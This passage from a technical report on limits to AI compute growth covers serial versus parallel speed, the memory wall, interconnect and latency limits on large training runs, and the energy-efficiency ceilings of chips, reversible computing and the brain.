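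Supercomputers changed in the same way. El Capitan, which led the June 2025 ranking, has 11 million cores and does 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Dongarra (2025). Its CPUs run at 1.8 GHz, little more than half the clock rate of a Pentium 4 from 2003.

That ranking uses a test called HPL, which solves a large, dense set of equations and suits parallel machines very well. A second test, HPCG, is closer to many physics simulations, where the numbers a core needs are scattered through memory. HPCG Benchmark reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on HPL but only 16 × 10¹⁵ on HPCG, or 3% of its theoretical peak. So even among programs that divide well, the benefit of parallel hardware can differ by a factor of nearly 30.

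### A 63,000-fold speedup without new hardware

Some of the lost growth can come from software that wastes less of the machine. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, showed how much waste there can be by multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one 18-core Intel computer. They began with four lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, and the calculation took about seven hours. They then improved the program in stages:

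- Rewriting it in C, a language that software translates into machine instructions before the program runs, made it 47 times as fast.
- Dividing the work among the 18 cores gave a further factor of between seven and eight. The cores spent much of their time waiting for data.
- Reordering the calculation, so that each core finished with a small block of numbers before fetching more from main memory, gave a factor of nearly 20.
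- Using the processor's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, gave a factor of about nine.

Multiplied together, these gains made the final program 62,806 times as fast as the original, and it finished in under half a second. Much of the improvement did not depend on parallel hardware, since the move from Python to C would have helped on a single-core Pentium too.

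The example also shows that such gains are limited. The final program used about 40% of the computer's peak arithmetic rate, so even perfect code could be only 2.5 times faster. Intel's existing library of mathematical routines was about as fast as the final program, so a programmer who had started with it would have gained almost nothing from the same steps. AI companies train their models with similar libraries, so nobody should expect these steps to make training 63,000 times faster.

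Better algorithms can go further because they reduce the amount of arithmetic. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson and colleagues, gives the example of the maximum-flow problem, which is to find how much can pass through a network such as a system of pipes. Since the late 1970s, new algorithms have sped up its solution nearly as much as new hardware has. But a breakthrough on one problem may not help with another, and further improvements get harder to find as people explore a problem. The paper warns that gains from software, algorithms and chip design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. In *Paper notes*, Mytton is even more doubtful about algorithms and asks how many published ones are ever used in the programs that most people write.

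Leiserson and colleagues expect the best results where one organisation controls a large piece of software or hardware, because it can change many parts together and keep the benefit. That description fits the big AI companies better than most of the Swedish firms in Thompson's study.

### What the episode can teach forecasters

By 2004, clock rates and transistor counts had both grown steadily for decades. Clock rates then levelled off while transistor counts kept climbing. A forecast that AI would stall for lack of faster processors would have been badly wrong, because the work of training a neural network can be divided among many processors. It would also have been wrong to expect every program to keep speeding up.

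A forecast about computing therefore has to specify which measure it depends on. The measures that matter for running more copies of an AI, or for larger training runs, have mostly kept growing. But clock rates have barely risen in two decades, which matters if a takeoff needs a single AI to get through a long chain of reasoning much faster.

People sometimes conclude from this history that the computer industry always finds a way around its limits. The best argument for this is that the industry has outdone pessimistic expert forecasts. The move from nMOS to CMOS solved the heat problem of the 1980s, and GPUs kept throughput growing after 2004. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modelled GPU-like chips in detail in 2011 and still failed to predict what came next. If specialists couldn't list those solutions in advance, their failure to list the next ones is weak evidence that there are none.

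But CMOS let clock rates keep rising for another 20 years, whereas nothing since 2004 has restored the old growth in serial speed. The industry used its transistors for parallel processing instead, which didn't help customers whose programs couldn't run in parallel. Air travel has a similar history. Airlines carry far more people than they used to, but airliners cruise no faster than in the 1960s, and Concorde, which was faster, retired in 2003 without a successor.

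Luck also played a part after 2004. Demand for video games had already funded the development of GPUs, and the most valuable new use of computers turned out to be large-scale matrix multiplication. If it had been something harder to run in parallel, such as fitting an ARIMA forecasting model, GPUs would have helped much less. Selection bias is also a problem, since people tend to look for lessons in industries that kept growing.

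Some of the methods that improved GPUs are hard to repeat. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Replacing a general-purpose core with a matrix unit brings a large gain, but only once. Power per chip has risen about tenfold since Fermi, and another tenfold rise would mean removing 25 kilowatts of heat from each GPU. New methods are still possible, but a forecast that extends the trend relies on methods that may not exist yet.

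Engineers have also had more success against some limits than others. They could manage heat by lowering the voltage, reducing precision or paying for more cooling. But no chip design since 1967 has changed Amdahl's law, because it is arithmetic. The law says that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much parallel hardware can speed up the whole. Programmers have got more out of parallel machines by shrinking that part or making the rest of the job bigger, and neither is possible when every step needs the result of the one before.

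## Why is moving data now a tighter limit than arithmetic?

Parallel chips run thousands of arithmetic units at once, and all of them need a steady supply of numbers. Moving those numbers now takes more energy than the arithmetic, and often more time. This is why the supercomputer Fugaku did badly on the HPCG benchmark.

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can arrive per second, and latency is the delay before it arrives. A van full of hard drives has high bandwidth and a latency of hours. A second van doubles the bandwidth but doesn't shorten the trip. Extra cables between computers also add bandwidth without reducing latency.

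### Why thinner wires are not faster

Copper wires connect the transistors on a chip. The time a signal takes to travel through a wire is proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance.

When manufacturers shrink a chip by the usual factor of 1.4, the width and thickness of each wire fall to 0.7 of their old values. The cross-section halves, so each millimetre of wire has twice the resistance. The capacitance per millimetre barely changes, because the surface facing neighbouring wires and the distance to them shrink by the same factor.

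With each generation, a short wire between neighbouring circuits shrinks to 0.7 of its old length. Its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4 and its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, so its delay stays the same. Dennard and colleagues worked this out in the same 1974 paper in which they predicted faster transistors. A wire that crosses the whole chip doesn't get shorter, because designers use the space they save for more circuits. Its delay doubles with each generation, reaching 32 times the original after five.

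Designers avoid the worst of this by making long wires thicker and adding repeaters, small circuits that refresh the signal along the way but take up space and use power. In copper wires a few tens of nanometres wide, electrons also scatter off the sides, which raises the resistance further.

The energy needed to send a signal has also stopped falling. A millimetre of wire has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads in every chip generation, so by the CV² formula, sending a bit at 0.75 volts takes up to 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per millimetre. Smaller transistors still reduce the energy of arithmetic, but the energy needed to send a bit a given distance can fall only if the voltage does.

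### The energy of fetching a number

Engineers still quote the energy figures for 45-nanometre chips that Mark Horowitz gave in a 2014 conference talk. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers with fractional parts took 3.7 picojoules. Fetching one 32-bit number took about 5 picojoules from a small memory on the same chip, and 650 to 1,300 from main memory, which was on separate chips several centimetres away. One fetch from main memory therefore used as much energy as 175 to 350 multiplications.

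AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package. Recent generations use roughly 4 picojoules to fetch each bit. Borecraft's *Micron is selling every tier of AI memory at once* reports that the newest kind, HBM4, is over 20% more efficient, which would bring this to about 3 picojoules per bit, or about 50 for a 16-bit number. An NVIDIA Rubin GPU running at its peak 16-bit rate uses about 0.6 picojoules per operation, including the power for cooling. Fetching a number therefore takes as much energy as about 80 operations. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it uses shorter numbers and includes the whole machine, but in both cases the fetch takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

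If a Rubin chip had to fetch two new numbers from memory for every multiplication, that traffic alone would use about 200 kilowatts, roughly 80 times the chip's power supply. The chip can run at full speed only by using each number many times before fetching another.

### Operations per byte

The usual measure of this reuse is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Each chip has a matching ratio, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) gives separate formulas for the time a chip needs to do the arithmetic and to move the data, and the longer of the two determines how long the program takes. If a program does fewer operations per byte than the chip's ratio, moving the data takes longer, and arithmetic units sit idle.

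A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, which together deliver about 22 terabytes per second at Borecraft's figure of 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. The chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a program has to do about 700 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach that rate.

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. With 8-bit numbers, the chip moves at least 3n² bytes for the two inputs and the result, so it does at most 2n/3 operations per byte. With 4,096 rows, that is about 2,700 operations per byte, and arithmetic is the limit. With 512 rows, it is only about 340, so data movement is the limit and about half of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. The two limits are equal at a little under 1,100 rows.

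Running a model is much harder on memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight it needs (weights are the model's internal numbers) and use each in a single multiplication and addition. That is two operations per byte, which would keep a Rubin at less than 0.3% of its peak. Companies therefore serve hundreds of users at once so that the chip uses each weight more times per read, but this doesn't speed up any one user's answer. Reading a prompt is easier on memory because the model can process all its tokens together. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* describes arithmetic as the limit on reading a prompt and memory bandwidth as the limit on generating the reply.

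The amount of memory near the chip also matters. SemiAnalysis calculated from the specifications that the newer of two NVIDIA systems should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the older one, but measured up to 2.31 times as much. The newer system had enough memory for a more efficient way of dividing a large model among its chips, and the older one did not.

### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic and memory the memory wall. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the memory manufacturer Micron said that the arithmetic rate of AI chips roughly triples every two years, while the bandwidth of memory such as HBM less than doubles, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At those rates, the gap grows by at least half every two years, or nearly eightfold in a decade. Micron benefits commercially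 from this message, but a 2024 paper by Gholami and colleagues reached similar numbers, which the cloud company Akash Network reports as threefold for arithmetic and 1.6-fold for memory.

The newest chips don't follow the trend closely. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, from 2022, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Four years later, the Rubin has 6.7 times the bandwidth and about eight times the 8-bit rate, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has risen only slightly. For 16-bit numbers, it has fallen from 295 operations per byte to about 180. It has risen sharply only for 4-bit numbers, where the Rubin's advertised 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than 2,000 operations per byte, though each byte then holds two numbers.

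Memory makers can still produce a big jump in bandwidth, but it takes a lot of silicon. In a package with two pieces of GPU silicon and eight HBM4 stacks, memory makes up about 90% of the silicon area, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). Heat is also a problem, because the bottom layers of a stack produce the most heat, which has to pass through all the other layers to reach the cooling on top. TrendForce also reports Micron's figure that HBM failures caused about 17% of the unplanned interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 models.

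Total installed bandwidth is growing much faster than bandwidth per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from buying more chips, which lets companies serve more users but doesn't help keep each chip's arithmetic units busy.

Hardware for running models has been improving faster than its arithmetic rate suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have missed almost half of that growth.

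### Four ways to divide a training run

Training adds a second kind of traffic, between chips. A model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights and passes the results on. In every training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through all the layers, then work backward to find the gradient, the change to each weight that would reduce the model's errors. Companies divide this work among tens of thousands of GPUs in four ways. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out what data the chips have to exchange in each.

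With data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before each update, the groups have to add their gradients together in an exchange called an all-reduce. Each group receives about two numbers per weight, or about two trillion numbers per update for a model with a trillion weights.

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips. Each chip computes only part of each sum, so the chips have to combine their partial results at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This produces so much traffic that companies usually limit tensor parallelism to a group of chips connected by fast links. In a standard H100 system, that group has eight GPUs. SemiAnalysis lists each GPU's bandwidth as 450 gigabytes per second within the group and 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second to the rest of the network.

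In pipeline parallelism, one set of chips handles the first few layers, another handles the next few, and so on. The chips send relatively little data between stages, only each token's intermediate results. But later stages sit idle until earlier ones finish. Engineers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. With N stages and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m) of the time. This fraction is 47% for ten stages and ten pieces, and 9% for ten stages and 90 pieces. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, but they too need a batch large enough to cut into many pieces.

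Expert parallelism works only for "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer has many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and uses one or a few of them for each token. The experts are on different chips, so the chips must send each token's intermediate results to wherever its experts are stored.

Large training runs combine these methods because cutting the work in several directions takes less communication than cutting it in one. But communication per operation still rises as the pieces get smaller. A matrix multiplication is like a block whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface is the data that has to move. If engineers split a cube among eight chips, each chip gets a smaller cube with an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so it moves twice as much data per operation.

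Small pieces also make latency more important. Janapa Reddi gives the time for an all-reduce among N chips as

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × (data ÷ bandwidth) + 2 × (N − 1) × latency

If 1,000 chips pass data around a ring, over links that each carry 50 gigabytes per second with a latency of one microsecond, combining a gigabyte takes about 40 milliseconds for the data transfer and 2 milliseconds for the total latency. Combining a megabyte takes only 0.04 milliseconds for the transfer, but the total latency is still 2 milliseconds. Other network arrangements reduce this latency, but none removes it.

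### Why utilisation falls near 10²⁸ FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these requirements to estimate how large a three-month training run could get with 2024 hardware and methods. Their simulation searched for the fastest combination of the four methods for each size of run. They assumed 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so a model with N weights needs about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations.

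They looked for the run size at which utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run uses, falls below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone. For ordinary models, this happened at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on NVIDIA's V100 chips, 3 × 10²⁸ on the later A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ on the H100. The H100 did slightly worse than the A100 because its arithmetic speed had improved more than its connections. A machine with eight H100s does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as one with eight A100s, but has only twice the network bandwidth.

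The main cause is that larger runs split each update among more chips. A hundredfold larger run needs a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months, but by the 120N² rule, its model has only ten times as many weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest useful batch to grow with the sixth root of computation, or about 2.2-fold here. Each update then has about 22 times as much arithmetic, shared among 100 times as many chips, so each chip does about a fifth as much arithmetic between exchanges of data. As runs grow, the exchanges eventually take longer than the arithmetic.

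A company can still go past this point if it accepts lower utilisation. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is inversely proportional to roughly the third or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, using 16 times as many chips halves utilisation, so the run still goes eight times as fast.

### The latency wall

Extra chips eventually stop speeding up training. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each update builds on the last one, so training contains a long chain of steps that have to happen in order. By Amdahl's law, this chain sets a minimum time for the whole run. If the run has a fixed time limit, it can't grow past the size at which the chain fills all the available time. This maximum size is called the latency wall.

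Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the shortest time for one matrix multiplication, including sending on the result, at 9 microseconds. They had measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication alone on an A100, and network delays are similar. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers does two multiplications per block going forward and two going backward. That makes 400 in a row, so one update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
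2. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, it can have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights.
5. At six operations per weight for every token, the run comes to 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The result is sensitive to every assumption. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens and therefore the number of weights, so the limit rises fourfold. Halving the latency or the number of layers also raises it fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

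Some of the estimate's assumptions are generous, such as leaving out hardware failures. Companies also often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. At 200 tokens per weight, the wall would be ten times lower. The estimate also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which adds sequential steps because the model generates long answers and learns from the ones that score well.

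### How large can a batch be?

The least certain number in the calculation is the batch size. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and a bigger sample makes it less noisy. Once the estimate is precise, extra tokens add very little. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed a formula for this, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

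At the critical batch size, an update makes half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91% of it, which is 1.8 times the progress for ten times the computation. Batches far above the critical size therefore waste most of the extra computation.

The critical batch size grows as training runs get larger, but researchers disagree about how quickly. If it grows with the sixth root of computation, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the growth roughly cancels out the effect of larger models having more layers, and the wall stays where it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root. That would put the wall at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

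Later measurements fall between the two. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' rule that the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. The rule gives about 4 million tokens for a run on 152 billion tokens, the largest in that paper, and nearly 60 million for a run on 40 trillion. Combining this growth rate with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula moves the wall to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, a hundred times further away. But a run of that size would use over 100,000 times as much data as the experiments.

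Other studies support larger batches but don't show how far batch sizes can keep growing. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the number of updates needed depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size while training two small models, and found that it starts near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off. One of the models trained slightly better with 43% fewer updates when its batches started small and grew during training. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 theory no longer fits modern training methods, but agrees that the best batch size rises as a model improves.

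### The training runs of 2026

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. H100s start to lose efficiency in runs 40 times that size, and the latency wall is at about 40,000 times that size. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues from Grok 4, training runs will reach the first point in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032.

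Data centres are growing fast enough to make the first date plausible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could do one run of more than 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. The site will use newer chips than the H100, with better links, and should lose less efficiency at that size.

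The second date is much less likely, because money would probably run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and a run would have to be more than 20 times larger to reach the latency wall. Chips have become cheaper since then, but not enough to make such a run affordable soon.

### What faster links and more sites would change

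Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. For each case, the table shows the size at which a three-month run on H100s would start to lose efficiency.

| Hardware | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 systems | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either improvement alone achieves little, because the other bottleneck soon limits the run. The industry has made more progress on bandwidth. NVIDIA's recent systems link 72 GPUs in a rack at full speed, compared with eight in a standard H100 machine. This lets companies use tensor parallelism across many more chips.

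Copper cables carry the fastest signals only a few metres, which makes it hard to extend such a group beyond a rack. Optical links can reach across a building and can also save power. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* links to a report that new optical switches save 3 kilowatts per rack at the cloud company Lambda. But optical links do little to reduce latency. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 metres through glass, no less than an electrical signal in a good cable, and converting between electrical and optical signals takes extra time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think present technology could cut latency about tenfold at most, since sending data between machines would then take only a few times as long as reading a chip's own memory.

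Spreading a run over several sites helps when no single site has enough electricity. If a run the size of Grok 4's has 2 trillion weights, uses batches of 50 million tokens and lasts three months, each update takes about ten seconds. A message's round trip to a site 1,000 kilometres away takes a hundredth of a second, which is negligible. If each site receives two 16-bit numbers per weight, that is 8 terabytes per update, or about 6 terabits per second, which a modern long-distance optical fibre can carry. Near the latency wall, though, an update takes only 3.6 milliseconds, less than the round trip, so the sites could not exchange gradients in time. They would have to make many updates separately between exchanges, which usually makes training less effective.

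Changing the models could raise the limit more than better cables would. The limit depends as strongly on the number of layers as on latency, so a model with half as many layers, each twice as large, would raise it fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much ability such a model would lose.

### Shorter runs and a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, three months is a long time to spend on one training run. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and a company in a hurry would have to give up that source of growth. The latency wall and the point where efficiency starts to fall both shrink with the square of the time available, because a shorter run allows fewer updates and therefore a smaller model. On 2024 hardware, the latency wall for a one-week run is about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and efficiency starts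 to fall near 10²⁶, which is less than Grok 4's training used. For a one-day run, the wall is below 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times what Grok 4's training used.

An AI company that wanted a new frontier model every day could not get one just by buying more chips. It would need much larger batches, lower latency or algorithms that learn more from less computation. It could also keep adjusting an existing model, which takes far fewer sequential steps than training a new one.

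## How far are chips and brains from the physical limits of computation?

Every operation on a chip produces heat. A site's power supply and the efficiency of its chips, measured in operations per joule (FLOP/J), limit how many operations it can do per second. Physics limits this efficiency for any computer that erases information, as all commercial chips do. Today's chips are millions of times below that physical limit, but the practical limits of silicon are much closer. Some people think the human brain is already near the physical limit, which would mean machines could never get much more thought out of a joule than people do.

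### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always costs some energy. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The least heat that will do this for one bit is

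energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvins), kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for a little over 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Refrigeration doesn't help. At 30 kelvins, each erasure releases a tenth as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to pump each joule of that heat out to a room-temperature environment, so the total energy is the same.

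The limit applies only to erasing bits. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit or for an operation that a computer could undo.

### From erased bits to operations

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) turned this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers that keeps an 8-bit result starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases 8. They added a little for intermediate steps and rounded to ten erasures per operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. They put current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement. This calculation is the basis for Forethought's estimate that the chip technology loop has room for a millionfold improvement.

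Ten erasures is a guess about circuit design, and real circuits erase more. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, which each turn two bits into one, and 48 full adders, which each turn three bits into two. If each of these discards a bit, one multiplication erases over 100 bits. Half the operations in a matrix multiplication are additions, which erase fewer bits, but counting gate by gate still lowers the ceiling by most of an order of magnitude.

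A better-designed circuit could also erase fewer than ten bits. In a large matrix multiplication, each input is used in thousands of operations, and a computer logically doesn't have to discard it after each one. So ten is neither the logical minimum nor the number that ordinary circuits erase. The true ceiling could be an order of magnitude higher or lower, but this matters little because chips are more than six orders of magnitude below it.

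### What silicon could reach

Landauer's limit holds for any computer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a lower ceiling on efficiency for chips built roughly as they are now. They chose 4-bit operations, which take the least energy, and examined how much energy transistors, wires and leakage would each use in the best possible design.

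A transistor needs an energy barrier to hold its state. If the barrier is only as high as the Landauer limit, thermal noise flips the bit about half the time. A reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times as much energy, and a conventional circuit turns nearly all of it into heat. Ho and colleagues estimate 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

They then estimated how many transistor switches a 4-bit operation takes. A compact 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10% change state in a given clock cycle, so an operation needs at least 30 switches. Real chips have a lot of extra circuitry. NVIDIA's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The estimate for a 4-bit operation therefore ranges from 30 to 3,000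 switches.

Ho and colleagues used the CV² formula for the wires. They allowed the capacitance per millimetre to fall to as little as a tenth of today's value. The wire per switch could be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and the voltage could be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At the midpoints of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale), wires and transistors each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

Leakage turned out not to matter much. With an older type of transistor, a chip the size of the H100 would leak about 520 watts, most of its power budget. Since the 2010s manufacturers have used FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the current better. With low-leakage FinFETs, the same chip would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Designers of fast chips accept more leakage than that, but Ho and colleagues judged it small enough to leave out, provided the voltage isn't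 too low.

They drew random values from every range and combined them. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit rating, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit numbers is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Davidson and colleagues took their figure of two orders of magnitude for present methods from this estimate, so it isn't independent evidence.

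Some of the assumptions look generous. The middle of the assumed voltage range is about 0.25 volts, but chips have stayed near 0.7 for years, and at that voltage the wires would use eight times as much energy. The estimate also covers only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching a 4-bit number from HBM4 memory takes about 12 picojoules, enough for more than 50,000 operations at the ceiling. A chip could get near the ceiling only if reading memory took far less energy or programs reused each number far more often.

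Industry forecasts have been more cautious. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that a logic operation used about 50,000 kT of energy, wires included. He expected this to level off at around 10,000 kT, with perhaps another fivefold improvement by 2030 from some new approach. The middle values in Ho and colleagues' 2023 model come to about 90 kT per switch. Although DeBenedictis was forecasting what manufacturers would build and Ho and colleagues were estimating the best that CMOS allows, the hundredfold gap is a reason to doubt that anyone will reach that limit soon.

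### The room left in 2026

The table compares the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin with the CMOS ceiling for numbers of the same bit length. Rubin's efficiency is based on 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | CMOS ceiling | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180-fold |
| 8-bit | 6.4 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 180-fold |
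| 4-bit | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240-fold |

Comparing a chip's rate in one number format with the ceiling for another gives a meaningless result. The Rubin's advertised 4-bit rate is only a factor of 15 below the 16-bit ceiling, while its 16-bit rate is almost a factor of 3,000 below the 4-bit ceiling.

The table slightly understates the Rubin's efficiency because its 2,500 watts covers more than the chip, while the 2023 comparison counted only the H100's own 700 watts. If the Rubin chip itself takes two-thirds of the 2,500 watts, the remaining room for improvement at 16 bits is about 120-fold. Either way, the chips of 2026 have used up less than a factor of two of the room that Ho and colleagues found in 2023. Much of the advertised progress since then has come from using numbers with fewer bits.

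Ho and colleagues cite a trend of GPU energy efficiency doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years, and reaching 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J would take about 60 years.

The 8-bit CMOS ceiling is about 25,000 times below the ceiling that Davidson and colleagues calculated. Most of this gap comes from the number of switches in each operation and the energy each switch uses. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a conventional circuit makes about 1,200 switches in an 8-bit operation, each using about 60 times the Landauer energy. Davidson and colleagues assumed ten erasures per operation. Better manufacturing can't close this gap because conventional circuits dissipate the energy of every switch, so engineers would need a different kind of circuit.

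### Reversible computing

When an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two. Applying a second Toffoli gate to the outputs restores the original bits.

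Engineers can build any computation from gates like this, but the intermediate results pile up, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that the gates saved. A reversible computer avoids this by running forward to the answer, copying it, and then running backward until every intermediate bit has returned to its starting value. This takes roughly twice as many steps as running forward alone.

The circuit must also avoid wasting the energy used to charge its wires. A conventional gate connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and later drains it, which loses all that energy. A reversible circuit raises the voltage gradually and then returns the charge to the supply. Taking twice as long roughly halves the energy lost.

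Using slower chips to save energy doesn't save money while hardware costs much more than electricity. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A reversible chip that ran at a tenth of the speed would save most of the $3,000, but the buyer would need ten of them to do the same work.

In 2014 DeBenedictis told MIRI that many respected scientists considered reversible computing feasible, but that he knew of no one with funding to work on it. He expected a demonstration below 1 kT per operation within a few years and no wide use by 2030, except perhaps in spacecraft or medical implants, where power is scarce. The field is still tiny. Its best-known researcher, Michael Frank, joined the startup Vaire Computing in 2024, and the company has since made a test chip designed to recover part of its energy. The Rubin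 and its main competitors are conventional chips. Reversible chips could in principle go far beyond the CMOS ceiling, but engineers would first have to develop new design tools and get from test circuits to mass production.

### Two estimates of the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he estimated that the brain is "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its ...", because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He concluded that a machine could do far more thinking per joule than a brain does.

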